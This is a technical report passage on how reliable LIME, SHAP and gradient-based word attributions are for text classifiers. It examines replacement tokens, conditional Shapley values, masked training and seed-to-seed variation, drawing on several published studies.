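The gradient norm ranks "plot" first because of the attention it receives. When removed words are replaced with an average filler, "plot" gets a score of zero. With the strange filler, "plot" ranks first again, and "dreadful" appears to support a positive review because the filler that replaces it is more negative.

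Norms also discard the sign. In Lopardo and colleagues' example review, all the methods they compare rate "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times embedding mark it as negative. The word with the highest attention weight is "popular".

The theorems cover one layer without ReLU units, and their assumptions may fail in deeper networks. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads each, which reached 82 per cent accuracy on film reviews. For one negative review, the correlation between the size of the LIME coefficients and the average attention in the first layer was 0.67. Attention therefore still seems to matter in the deeper network, but this result comes from a single text and provides little evidence about off-subspace directions.

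### A two-layer ReLU network

In the ReLU network that Melamed and colleagues analyse, each word does have its own leftover weights. The following estimate of how these weights affect removal scores is original to this report. It is first-order, so it assumes that removing a word changes the input too little to switch any neuron on or off.

To first order, removing word $j$ changes the output by the product of the gradient and the displacement $D_j$. The off-subspace part of this product is the sum of $u_i\, \hat{w}_i \cdot D_j$ over the $k$ active neurons. The entries of $\hat{w}_i$ still have their initial variance of $1/d$, and each $u_i^2$ is $1/m$. With fixed embeddings, the off-subspace part of the score is therefore normally distributed across seeds, with mean zero and standard deviation

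$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m d}}\ \bigl\| D_j^{\perp} \bigr\|,$$

where $D_j^{\perp}$ is the off-subspace component of the displacement. The linear classifier gave the same result without the factor $\sqrt{k/m}$, which appears here because inactive neurons contribute nothing.

For the dimensions of the film-review classifier ($d = 32{,}000$ and $p = 64$) with half the neurons active, the standard deviation is about 0.004 per unit of length. If all 64 dimensions of a word are unused, its gradient norm is about 0.032. This is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{p} = 8$ because the gradient norm combines the leftover weights from all 64 dimensions, whereas a removal score depends on them in only one direction.

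The gradient norm also combines the on-subspace and off-subspace parts by adding their squares, which hides much of what the network has learned. In the earlier example with 52 unused dimensions per word, the on-subspace gradient of "dreadful" has length 0.010 but raises the norm by only 0.0017, which is less than the norm's chance variation of about 0.0028.

In a removal score, the two parts add directly instead. If the displacement goes as far along the on-subspace gradient as it goes off the subspace, the learned part is 0.010 per unit of length and the random part is typically 0.004. By this estimate, removal is clearly less vulnerable than the gradient norm, but not immune. For the replacement embedding in the linear calculation, whose off-subspace displacement is 7.2, the typical random error falls from 0.04 to about 0.03, and the largest among 85 words falls from 0.1 to about 0.08.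 A replacement of the same length that pointed exactly along a word's leftover gradient would produce an error of about 0.2, but there is no reason to expect an ordinary token to point that way.

Retraining the network from another seed with the same embeddings would test this estimate. As in the linear classifier, errors from leftover weights should have random signs and change with the seed. In published comparisons of explanations across seeds, other things besides the initial weights change too. A more specific test is to divide the initial weights by ten, which should also divide the errors by ten, as it does the off-subspace gradient in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues.

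### Where the first-order estimate fails

Removing a word is a much larger step than the infinitesimal one that defines a gradient. The error this causes in a first-order estimate depends on how many neurons switch on or off. For random weights, the probability that a neuron is active on one of two inputs but not the other is the angle between the inputs divided by 180 degrees. If a text has 500 word embeddings of equal length, replacing one with zeros turns the input by 2.6 degrees and switches about 1.4 per cent of neurons, so the first-order estimate should be decent. Training changes the weights, so these figures are only a guide.

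LIME rarely removes just one word. On a long text, its samples are missing a weighted average of 30 per cent of the words. At that level, the angle is 33 degrees and 18 per cent of the neurons switch. With half the words missing, 25 per cent switch. A word's coefficient therefore reflects its effect under many different sets of active neurons, most of them unlike the set for the original text.

This averaging does not remove the random error. A neuron that is active in half of the altered texts contributes half of its leftover weights to the average. The standard deviation would fall from 0.0040 to 0.0028 per unit of length if every neuron were like that, and would not fall at all if the same neurons were active in every altered text. Shapley values are also averages over many altered texts, so the same limits apply.

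The prediction that errors have no preferred sign can fail too. When a neuron's input on the real text is close to zero, random changes from filler tokens raise its output on average, because ReLU cuts off the negative values. Some neurons raise the score and others lower it, and whether these effects cancel depends on what the network has learned. If they don't, part of the error may keep its sign from seed to seed. This part should be tiny for a single filler, but it grows roughly with the square of the off-subspace displacement, so it would be about 25 times as large in a text with 25 fillers. Averaging scores over seeds would reduce the random error but not this part.

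### How the bandwidth can reverse a sign

The same dependence on missing words explains how "came" could have a negative coefficient at a bandwidth near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2 in the experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau. They do not trace the reversal to particular words, but a rule with two words is enough to produce one. Suppose "came" raises the score by 0.35 in a text without "late" and lowers it by 0.15 in a text with "late":

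$$f = 0.35\, z_{\text{came}} - 0.5\, z_{\text{came}}\, z_{\text{late}}.$$

In a long review that contains both "came" and "late", removing "came" raises the score by 0.15, so one would expect "came" to have a negative coefficient. The formula for word-presence rules gives it a coefficient of 0.35 minus half the coefficient for a two-word rule. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the two-word coefficient is 0.80 and "came" gets −0.05. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the two-word coefficient is 0.63 and "came" gets +0.03. With an unlimited bandwidth, "came" gets +0.10, which is also its Shapley value. The coefficient rises because a wider bandwidth gives more weight to texts from which "late" has been removed, and in those texts "came" raises the score.

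Each of these coefficients averages the effect of "came" over a different collection of texts. They are all computed correctly, and no adversarial direction is involved. In a classifier that is linear in word presence, the bandwidth would make no difference, so a reversal beyond sampling noise is a sign of interactions between words.

Not every interaction leads to a reversal. For the tree with "food", "about" and "everything", Mardaoui and Garreau found the same order of words at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35, although the sizes of the coefficients change. On a long text, their formula gives "food" a coefficient of only about 0.2 at a bandwidth of 0.05, because LIME then seldom deletes "food" together with one of the other two words.

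A smaller bandwidth does not remove the effect of adversarial directions. It keeps the altered texts closer to the original, so a typical sample has fewer fillers and fewer neurons switch, but even a single filler can move the input out of the data subspace, and the first-order error remains. The scores also become noisier, as Mardaoui and Garreau observed at a bandwidth of 0.05, because fewer of the 5,000 samples carry much weight.

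## Replacement tokens and texts the classifier never saw

In the simple classifiers, adversarial directions affected removal scores only if removing a word moved the input outside the data distribution. Whether this happens with real software depends on what replaces the word and whether the classifier's training data included that replacement.

### What the software puts in place of a word

LIME deletes words by default, but users who run it through another library may get the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead without choosing it. The ferret library, which explains transformer classifiers, turns deletion off when it calls LIME, and DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* has deletion off by default. ELI5, which has its own LIME-style explainer, deletes words.

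Many large language models generate text from left to right and have no mask token, so SHAP replaces hidden tokens with "..." instead. SHAP can also merge a run of hidden tokens into a single mask token. Its documentation gives the default for this option as "auto" without explaining when merging happens. If every token in an 85-token review is hidden, the classifier receives one mask token with merging and 85 without it. It may respond quite differently to these two inputs, so choosing the setting explicitly is safer.

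| Replacement | Typical use | Does the classifier meet it in training? | Likely to leave the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | LIME, ELI5 | The remaining words yes, the broken sentences rarely | Only through odd word combinations |
| "UNKWORDZ" | LIME with word order | Not as a string | Yes |
| Mask token | SHAP | In pretraining, but not in ordinary fine-tuning | Yes, especially in large numbers |
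| "..." | SHAP without a mask token | Yes, but rarely many times in one text | In large numbers |
| Unknown-word token | Research on word removal | Often if the vocabulary is small, otherwise hardly ever | If it is rare in training |
| Padding or zero vector | Research on word removal | Padding at the ends of texts, not between words | Yes, between words |

Tokenizers handle "UNKWORDZ" differently. A classifier with a fixed list of whole words converts it to the unknown-word token or drops it. A tokenizer that splits rare words into pieces breaks each "UNKWORDZ" into several meaningless fragments, which also shift the words after it to later positions.

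The unknown-word token can also be a poor replacement because its embedding may be untrained. If a classifier learns its embeddings from scratch and its vocabulary covers every training word, this token never occurs in training. Without regularisation, its embedding then keeps its random initial value, so retraining from another seed gives a different replacement embedding. In a linear classifier, this changes every word's score, because the score is the weight times the displacement.

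The mask token comes from BERT, a transformer that many text classifiers build on. BERT's pretraining hides some tokens in ordinary text and teaches the network to guess them. It selects 15 per cent of the tokens, then replaces 80 per cent of these with the mask token and 10 per cent with random tokens, so about 12 per cent of a pretraining text consists of mask tokens. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on labelled texts, which normally contain no mask tokens.

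LIME and SHAP usually hide more than 12 per cent of a text's words. When SHAP adds words in a random order, the number of other words still hidden is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. About 88 per cent of the comparisons behind an exact Shapley value therefore involve texts with more than that share hidden. When LIME uses the mask token as its placeholder, such texts carry about three quarters of the sample weight at the default bandwidth. So even a classifier trained with the mask token has rarely processed so many at once.

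However, an unfamiliar text can lie in the data subspace. If the embeddings of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens span all 768 dimensions and the tokens can occur at most positions, a text full of mask tokens lies in the subspace that real texts span, although no real text resembles it. The experiments below test whether classifiers handle unfamiliar texts badly. They do not isolate the off-subspace component, so they support a broader concern than the bias toward adversarial directions.

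### Scores that depend on an untrained response

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) considers a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Explaining a prediction involves replacing the word with the mask token. The altered text is therefore always a lone mask token, and the classifier was never trained on what to output for it.

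Suppose a classifier gives the one-word texts "dreadful", "plot" and "superb" probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 of being positive. For a one-word text, LIME and SHAP both reduce to the output for the word minus the output for the mask token. If the output for the mask token is 0.50, the scores are −0.45, 0 and +0.45, which match the words' sentiment. If another training run leaves the outputs for the three words unchanged but gives the mask token 0.90, the scores become −0.85, −0.40 and +0.05. "Plot" now looks like strong evidence for a negative label, and "superb" looks almost irrelevant.

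Hase and colleagues argue that the classifier's output on such a text depends largely on the initial weights, the order of the training data and the designer's choice of architecture and settings. People expect an explanation to describe what the model has learned from data, so they will misread one based on these outputs. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

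This differs from an older objection that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the text was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for one trained classifier, since replacing the word caused the fall. The explanation can thus be faithful to the classifier's behaviour on the altered texts and still mislead, as the inflated score for "plot" does in the first two-word example.

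ELI5's documentation suggests checking an explanation by removing the highlighted words and seeing whether the prediction changes. In its example, removing words such as "kidney" and "medication" from a newsgroup post changes the probabilities a lot. But this check repeats the operation that produced the explanation, so it can show that the classifier responds to the deletion, but not whether the classifier learned that response from data.

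The argument about seeds is plausible. Hase and colleagues measure something related, how accurately classifiers label texts with missing tokens, but they do not measure how much explanations vary with the seed.

### How classifiers respond to missing words

Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised pretraining procedure, using ten seeds each. One task was SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The other was SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They hid a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and compared five ways of hiding them:

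- deleting the tokens
- replacing them with the mask token
- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- using the attention mask, which stops the rest of the network from reading the hidden tokens but leaves the other tokens in place
- averaging the prediction over replacements drawn from a language model

Since the hidden tokens are the same each time, any difference in accuracy should come from the replacement. The mask token and the attention mask worked best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa.

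This favours SHAP's default over LIME's for such classifiers, although accuracy measures only indirectly how familiar a text is. The attention mask also needs no replacement embedding, but it requires access to model inputs beyond the text, so it is not a pure black-box method.

The language model scored worst, often by more than 10 points, but the comparison was unfair to it. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random choices of hidden tokens for the other methods, but used only one choice for the language model because it was so slow. A language model that fills in 80 per cent of a sentence also writes a largely new sentence, whose correct label may be different, so low accuracy doesn't show that the text is unfamiliar.

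Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show in *Robust Infidelity* how much similar classifiers can differ in their response to replacement tokens. They ranked the words of each text by integrated gradients, using BERT and RoBERTa models trained on four datasets. They then replaced the words one by one with the unknown-word token, starting with the most important, until the prediction changed.

On a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the two models had similar F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) on ordinary texts, at 90.3 and 90.7. Yet BERT's prediction stayed the same throughout for only 9 per cent of the comments, compared with 86 per cent for RoBERTa. The gap was much smaller on the other three datasets. On SST-2, for example, the figures were 35.0 and 35.5 per cent.

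About 91 per cent of the validation comments in the Wikipedia data are harmless. If the tested comments had a similar mix, BERT must have labelled most of the harmless ones toxic at some point as words were removed. In such a classifier, a neutral word could look like evidence that a comment is harmless because the unknown-word token pushes the output toward "toxic". RoBERTa's stability seems more sensible, since removing words from a polite comment rarely makes it toxic.

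Their example from a positive film review shows how the replacement affects a single word. The original phrase is "The beautiful images and solemn words". The classifier's probability for the positive class changes as follows:

| Words removed so far | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| also "images" | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| also "solemn" | 71.7% | 88.0% |
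| also "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| also "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

Replacing "solemn" with the unknown-word token lowers the probability by 24.7 points, while deleting it lowers the probability by 8.4. Removing "The" next raises the probability by 14.3 points with the token and 6.2 with deletion, so "The" looks like evidence against a positive review. These are single steps in one sequence. LIME and SHAP average over many such comparisons, so a classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar texts can determine what they report.

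Crothers and colleagues also compared the network's internal representations of masked and ordinary texts. On SST-2, where sentences averaged 12 tokens, replacing two important words moved the representations far from those of ordinary sentences in a two-dimensional plot. Two replacements had a smaller effect on the Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens. Such plots distort distances, and they don't show that the unusual representations caused the change in output. Still, the result suggests short texts are more vulnerable to a strange replacement.

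### Sampling replacements from a language model

One remedy is to replace a word with other words that could plausibly stand in the same place. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use BERT to estimate the probability of each candidate and average the classifier's output over the candidates:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i}).$$

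Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is a candidate replacement for that word. The word's score is the log-odds of the class for the original text minus the log-odds for this average.

In their example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.979 to "It's also, clearly, great fun" being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which cuts the odds by a factor of almost six. Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers it to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a very low probability there, so it hardly affects the average.

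Kim and colleagues then compared average scores for words that human annotators of SST-2 had tagged as neutral. Over 500 explanations, the average was 0.175 with padding and 0.053 with sampled replacements. This is fairly direct evidence that a poor replacement inflates the scores of neutral words. Shrinking all scores could also lower the average, but the ranking improved too. The ten highest-scoring tokens included 72 per cent of the words tagged as positive with sampled replacements, compared with 64 per cent with padding. However, agreement with the tags measures how plausible an explanation is to people rather than how faithful it is to the classifier.

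They also replaced the highest-ranked words and measured how quickly the predicted probability fell. The average area under the probability curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. The advantage is small, and the test favours their method because both draw replacements from BERT.

Kim and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to neural networks' general tendency to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. If so, removing any word would lower the probability of the predicted class, and every word would appear to support the prediction. Unlike the error from leftover weights, this one would always have the same sign, so averaging over seeds would not remove it. The film-review phrase is an exception to the tendency, since confidence rose again after most of its words were removed.

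Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, propose a similar method that draws 100 replacements per word. They describe a hypothetical classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would change its prediction, while deleting a word from a negative review would change nothing. Both sets of scores would reflect the classifier's response to bad grammar.

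Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with scores from deleting words, using three RoBERTa classifiers. The average correlation was 0.60 for natural language inference, 0.52 for sentiment classification on SST-2 and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A low correlation is expected for grammar because deleting a word often changes the correct label. These correlations show that the choice of replacement affects the scores, but not which scores are better.

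Their main example shows a side effect of sampling. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only their method gives "forced" a high score. The language model's replacements include "warm", "beautiful" and "nice", each of which makes the classifier predict a positive review. The score therefore reflects the effect of adding praise as well as that of removing criticism.

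Sampling takes a lot of computation when an explanation needs many altered texts. Hase and colleagues drew ten samples per text and found the method more than ten times slower than the alternatives. Drawing ten samples for each of LIME's 5,000 altered texts would require 50,000 runs of the classifier, plus the runs of the language model.

The quality of the replacements also falls as more words go missing. Harbecke and Alt expect the language model's errors to grow if someone combines their method with SHAP. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues stop their test after replacing 20 per cent of the tokens. LIME's altered texts lack 30 per cent of their words on average, even after weighting, so sampling replacements is less reliable for LIME and SHAP than for methods that remove one word at a time.

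### Conditional Shapley values and the words a classifier ignores

Conditional Shapley values extend the same idea to every subset of words by averaging the classifier's output over real texts that contain the visible words. Sarpong and Commey note that conditional values agree with marginal (also called interventional) values only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not independent.

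The difficulty is computing the average, because few real texts share any particular set of words. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes two ways to estimate it. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features. The other uses supervised learning to estimate the value of each subset directly. For example, one can train a second network $g$ to predict the classifier's output $f(X)$ from texts with random words hidden. The squared error

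$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(f(X) - g(X_S)\bigr)^2\bigr]$$

is smallest when $g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, which is exactly the conditional value of the subset $S$.

The second network needs its own training run, but each subset then takes only one evaluation. The scores depend on how well $g$ has learned, and a long text has far more subsets than $g$ can be trained on. Hase and colleagues make the related objection that a separate model, which other researchers use to evaluate explanations, may not reflect the classifier under study.

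The main objection to conditional values is that they give credit to words the classifier ignores. Suppose again that "Los" and "Angeles" only occur together, and that the pair appears in 10 per cent of texts. A classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Los" and 0 otherwise, regardless of "Angeles". But any real text that contains "Angeles" also contains "Los", so the conditional value is 1 if either word is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Each word therefore gets a Shapley value of $(1 - 0.1)/2 = 0.45$.

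Replacing one word at a time with a language model's suggestions has a different problem. A perfect language model always restores "Angeles" after "Los" and "Los" before "Angeles", so the classifier's output never changes and both words get a score of zero.

| Method | "Los" | "Angeles" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with deletion or a neutral fixed replacement | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.45 |
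| Language-model replacement, one word at a time | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One defence of conditional values is that a classifier that checks for "Angeles" instead of "Los" would give the same output on every real text. The claim that the classifier uses "Los" is therefore about texts that never occur. Any method that scores the two words differently must rely on the classifier's behaviour on such texts, which conditional values are meant to avoid.

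This reply is convincing if the aim is to understand predictions on ordinary texts. It is much weaker for a malware detector, because attackers can write scripts unlike anything in the training data. For example, if the detector checks only one of two strings that normally occur together, an analyst needs to know which one.

Conditional values also may not stop explanations from highlighting neutral words. They remove the influence of strange replacements, but they can highlight a neutral word just because it tends to appear alongside words the classifier uses. If "plot" is more common in negative reviews, it will receive credit for a negative prediction even if the classifier ignores it. A neutral word's high conditional score therefore does not show that the classifier relies on that word.

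### Training the classifier on masked text

The other approach is to train the classifier on altered texts, so that it learns from data how to respond to the replacement. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the original label. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens.

For BERT on SNLI, this improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. The largest reported gap, between zeros and the attention mask with 80 per cent of the tokens hidden, was 2.2 points. Across six datasets, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average, with results ranging from a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 1.5. Each batch contains twice as many texts, so an epoch takes about twice as long. This still takes less computation than the filter of Melamed and Caruana,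 which requires retraining several networks.

Masked training also made LIME's top words seem less important. Hase and colleagues ran LIME with the attention mask, removed the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and averaged the fall in the classifier's confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the fall was 52.0 points for ordinary classifiers and 36.3 points for those trained on masked text. Masked training reduced the fall on all six datasets, by between 8 and 35 per cent.

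Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar texts distort such tests by making it easier to push a classifier's confidence to an extreme. On SNLI, trying 1,000 random subsets of a text's tokens was enough to find a few tokens that kept an ordinary classifier as confident as the full text did. After the classifier was trained on masked texts, the best subsets left its confidence about 15 points lower. This search resembles an adversarial attack that can only hide words.

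But masked training produces a different classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar texts. Training that often leaves only a few words visible encourages the classifier to use every available clue. In the "Los Angeles" example, it would learn to respond to either word, because many masked copies lack one of them. Removing a few top words would then affect its predictions less, because it could use the remaining words. An explanation that credits "Angeles" would also be correct, since the classifier would now use that word.

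The proportion of tokens masked in training should probably change if such a classifier will be explained with LIME. The masked copies lack at least half of their tokens, whereas texts that lack less than half carry about 82 per cent of LIME's sample weight. Drawing the number of hidden words as LIME does would make the masked copies more like the texts used in the explanation. Training on the exact texts used in an explanation is easier for LIME than for search methods, whose texts depend on the classifier's outputs. Hase and colleagues estimate that using real explanations throughout training could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the network.

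Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the seed and the designer's choices may still influence explanations after masked training. Masked training also helps only people who can train the classifier, and those who use a commercial language model as a classifier usually can't. The experiments described here used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller networks, so they give little indication of how a commercial model responds to dozens of "..." tokens. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still lists unrealistic altered inputs among the common failures of these methods. When users can only query a model, the practical option is to repeat the explanation with several replacements and distrust any word whose score changes with the replacement.

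## LIME, SHAP and gradients compared on trained text classifiers

If LIME and SHAP shared the gradient norm's faults, all three would tend to highlight the same tokens in texts where no token matters. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, created this situation by fine-tuning transformers on random labels, then recorded which token each method ranked first. Plain gradients strongly favoured certain positions in the text, while LIME and Partition SHAP usually had a much weaker positional bias.

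### Explanations of classifiers trained on random labels

Every text in the experiment has 20 tokens in random order. The first dataset uses only "table", "the" and the full stop, and the second uses only commas and full stops. In the third, each text consists of 20 different punctuation marks. Each dataset has 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The labels are random, so neither the tokens nor their positions help to predict them.

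Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on each dataset, using ten seeds. The F1 scores were between 0.33 and 0.55, which is about chance. They then ran LIME, Partition SHAP and four gradient methods from the ferret library, and counted how often each position and each kind of token ranked first. An unbiased method would produce roughly equal counts.

They compare two sets of counts, converted to proportions $P$ and $Q$, by their Jensen–Shannon distance:

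$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It enters three measures of bias:

- **Bias-agg** is the distance between a method's counts, pooled over the ten seeds, and an even spread.
- **Bias-cons** is the average distance between the counts for two different seeds.
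- **Bias-attr** is the average distance between one method's pooled counts and those of the other methods.

Suppose one of the 20 positions comes first more often than the others, which share the rest equally. A distance of 0.15 from an even spread then means that this position comes first in about 15 per cent of texts instead of 5. A distance of 0.39 means 42 per cent, and 0.66 means 76 per cent. The table gives Bias-agg, with BERT before the slash and ModernBERT after it.

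| Preference | Method | "table", "the", full stop | Commas and full stops | Unique punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| Position | LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |
| Position | Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Kind of token | Partition SHAP | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
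| Kind of token | LIME | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Kind of token | Plain gradient | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.56 |

In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, plain gradients have the largest position bias of the six methods and differ most from the others. On commas and full stops, for example, the plain gradient for ModernBERT mostly highlights tokens at the start of the text. LIME and SHAP therefore do not simply reproduce the gradient's biases, although they have some of their own.

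Preferences for a kind of token are mostly weaker in the first two datasets. The main exception is the plain gradient for ModernBERT on the first dataset, at 0.30. If one of the three tokens accounted for the whole excess, it would come first in about 68 per cent of texts instead of 33 per cent. LIME's 0.05 would put it first in about 39 per cent.

Every token here is neutral, so the experiment shows which neutral tokens a method ranks highest, but not whether it would rank a neutral token above an informative one. Ranking some neutral tokens above others also does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the output of a classifier trained on random labels may actually depend more on the first token than on the others.

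Kamp and colleagues checked faithfulness by removing the top token and measuring the change in the probability of the correct label. The average change was close to zero for every method. But the "correct" labels are random, so increases and decreases should cancel in the average even if removing the token changes the output a lot. We can therefore learn little from this check about what the classifiers use.

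The experiment provides even less evidence about adversarial directions, because it does not measure the off-subspace component of the gradient or vary the replacement. Taking only the top token also discards the size of the scores, so a large spurious score counts the same as a tiny difference between irrelevant tokens.

### What happens when there is something to find

The second experiment by Kamp and colleagues uses real sentences on topics such as climate change and traffic. The classifier must detect whether a text contains causal statements. Each text joins three sentences, and either all three make a causal claim or none does. The dataset includes each set of three sentences in all six orders, so a method without a position preference should pick its top word equally often from each place in the text.

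BERT and ModernBERT both reached F1 scores above 0.98. LIME's top words for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". Integrated gradients for ModernBERT highlighted some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "temperature". The LIME result suggests that explanation methods that remove words do not inevitably highlight neutral words, at least when the classifier has learned a clear signal.

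Position preferences were also weaker. In BERT, the top word came slightly more often from the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. In ModernBERT, all methods had a Bias-agg of 0.01 to 0.03 on texts without causal statements. On texts with causal statements, Bias-agg ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because they refer to three sentences instead of 20 tokens.

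The methods highlighted more function words and punctuation when a text had no causal statement. The classifier can recognise such a text by the absence of causal verbs, but a method that scores the words present cannot highlight a missing verb. Highlights on neutral words can therefore appear in only one class even if no adversarial direction is involved. This explanation fits the film review in Melamed and Caruana less well, because that review contains many negative words.

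### Do explanations change with the seed?

Retraining the classifier from another seed should change the errors from leftover weights, as the estimate for the two-layer ReLU network predicts. Bias-cons provides some evidence on this. For kinds of token in BERT, the average distance between two seeds is 0.19, but after pooling ten seeds, the average distance from an even spread is only 0.05 and 0.04 on the first two datasets.

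This is roughly what we would expect if different seeds favoured different tokens. Suppose each seed's counts deviate independently from an even spread, by a typical distance $\sigma$. Two seeds are then about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ apart, while the pooled counts of ten seeds are about $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$ from an even spread. The pooled distance is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, and $0.19/4.5 \approx 0.04$. The match is rough because 0.19 is an average over all three datasets and six methods.

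The same calculation does not match the pooled averages for positions. The average distance between two seeds is 0.26 for BERT, so unrelated preferences would leave about 0.06 after pooling. The actual averages are 0.21, 0.31 and 0.30, so the seeds mostly share their position preferences. ModernBERT seeds also share preferences for particular tokens, with pooled averages of 0.15 and 0.29 on two of the datasets.

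In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. They trained one pair for each combination of model and dataset. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each, and the datasets were financial headlines, SST-2 sentences, IMDB reviews and short biographies labelled by profession. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same prediction for 88 to 98 per cent of texts.

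For texts with the same prediction, Zafar and colleagues took the top quarter of tokens from each explanation. They divided the number of shared tokens by the number that appeared in either list. Two random lists would score about 14 per cent. They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one, which they made by giving the layers on top of the encoder (the main body of the transformer) fresh random weights. These are the averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset:

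| Method | Overlap between two seeds | Overlap between trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With an overlap of 65 per cent, about 79 per cent of each list also appears in the other, so Kernel SHAP is fairly stable but still changes about one top token in five. The top tokens by gradient norm can change a lot between classifiers. For an SST-2 sentence calling a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", one classifier's top tokens included "substance", "rather" and "movie", and the other's included "heart" and "suspense". The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn", although both classifiers labelled the sentence positive.

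Gradient norms are largest on much the same tokens in the trained classifier as in one whose top layers are untrained, so they must depend mostly on the encoder. This may be because the classifier has a single attention layer, where gradient norms can become nearly proportional to the attention weights. Kernel SHAP's top tokens change far more between the two classifiers, so its scores depend more on what the classifier has learned.

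Explanations can also legitimately differ between seeds. Zafar and colleagues point out that a review may contain several words of praise, each enough for a positive prediction. Two classifiers could therefore rely on different words and still make the same prediction. Kernel SHAP also added sampling noise, because it evaluated only slightly more than 2,000 altered versions of each text.

Neither study properly tests the initialization account, because the classifiers it compares start from the same pretrained encoder. In the experiments of Zafar and colleagues, fine-tuning changed at most the encoder's last two layers. If pretraining left random sensitivities in the encoder, every classifier would inherit them, and the resulting shared errors would count as agreement. Low agreement could also have causes other than leftover weights. A proper test would use encoders pretrained from different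 seeds and check whether the off-subspace component causes the scores to change.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used many more seeds. They fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models per English task and selected groups of about equal accuracy. They used layer-wise relevance propagation rather than LIME or SHAP. This method passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

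In the simplest task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. The explanations from 100 models agreed almost perfectly and gave high scores only to the name. When a random word replaced "James", no word marked the second class, and each model's explanation correlated at only about 0.7 with the average of the others, which corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models.

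The words with the highest average scores in that class were near the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced name. This resembles the position preferences that Kamp and colleagues found with random labels. It also suggests that explanations vary more when a class has no distinctive words. On real texts, Loncour and colleagues found that explanations were more stable for classifiers separating mathematics from astrophysics abstracts than for those separating news from opinion articles. They think this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the articles were also longer.

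### Questions reduced to a single word

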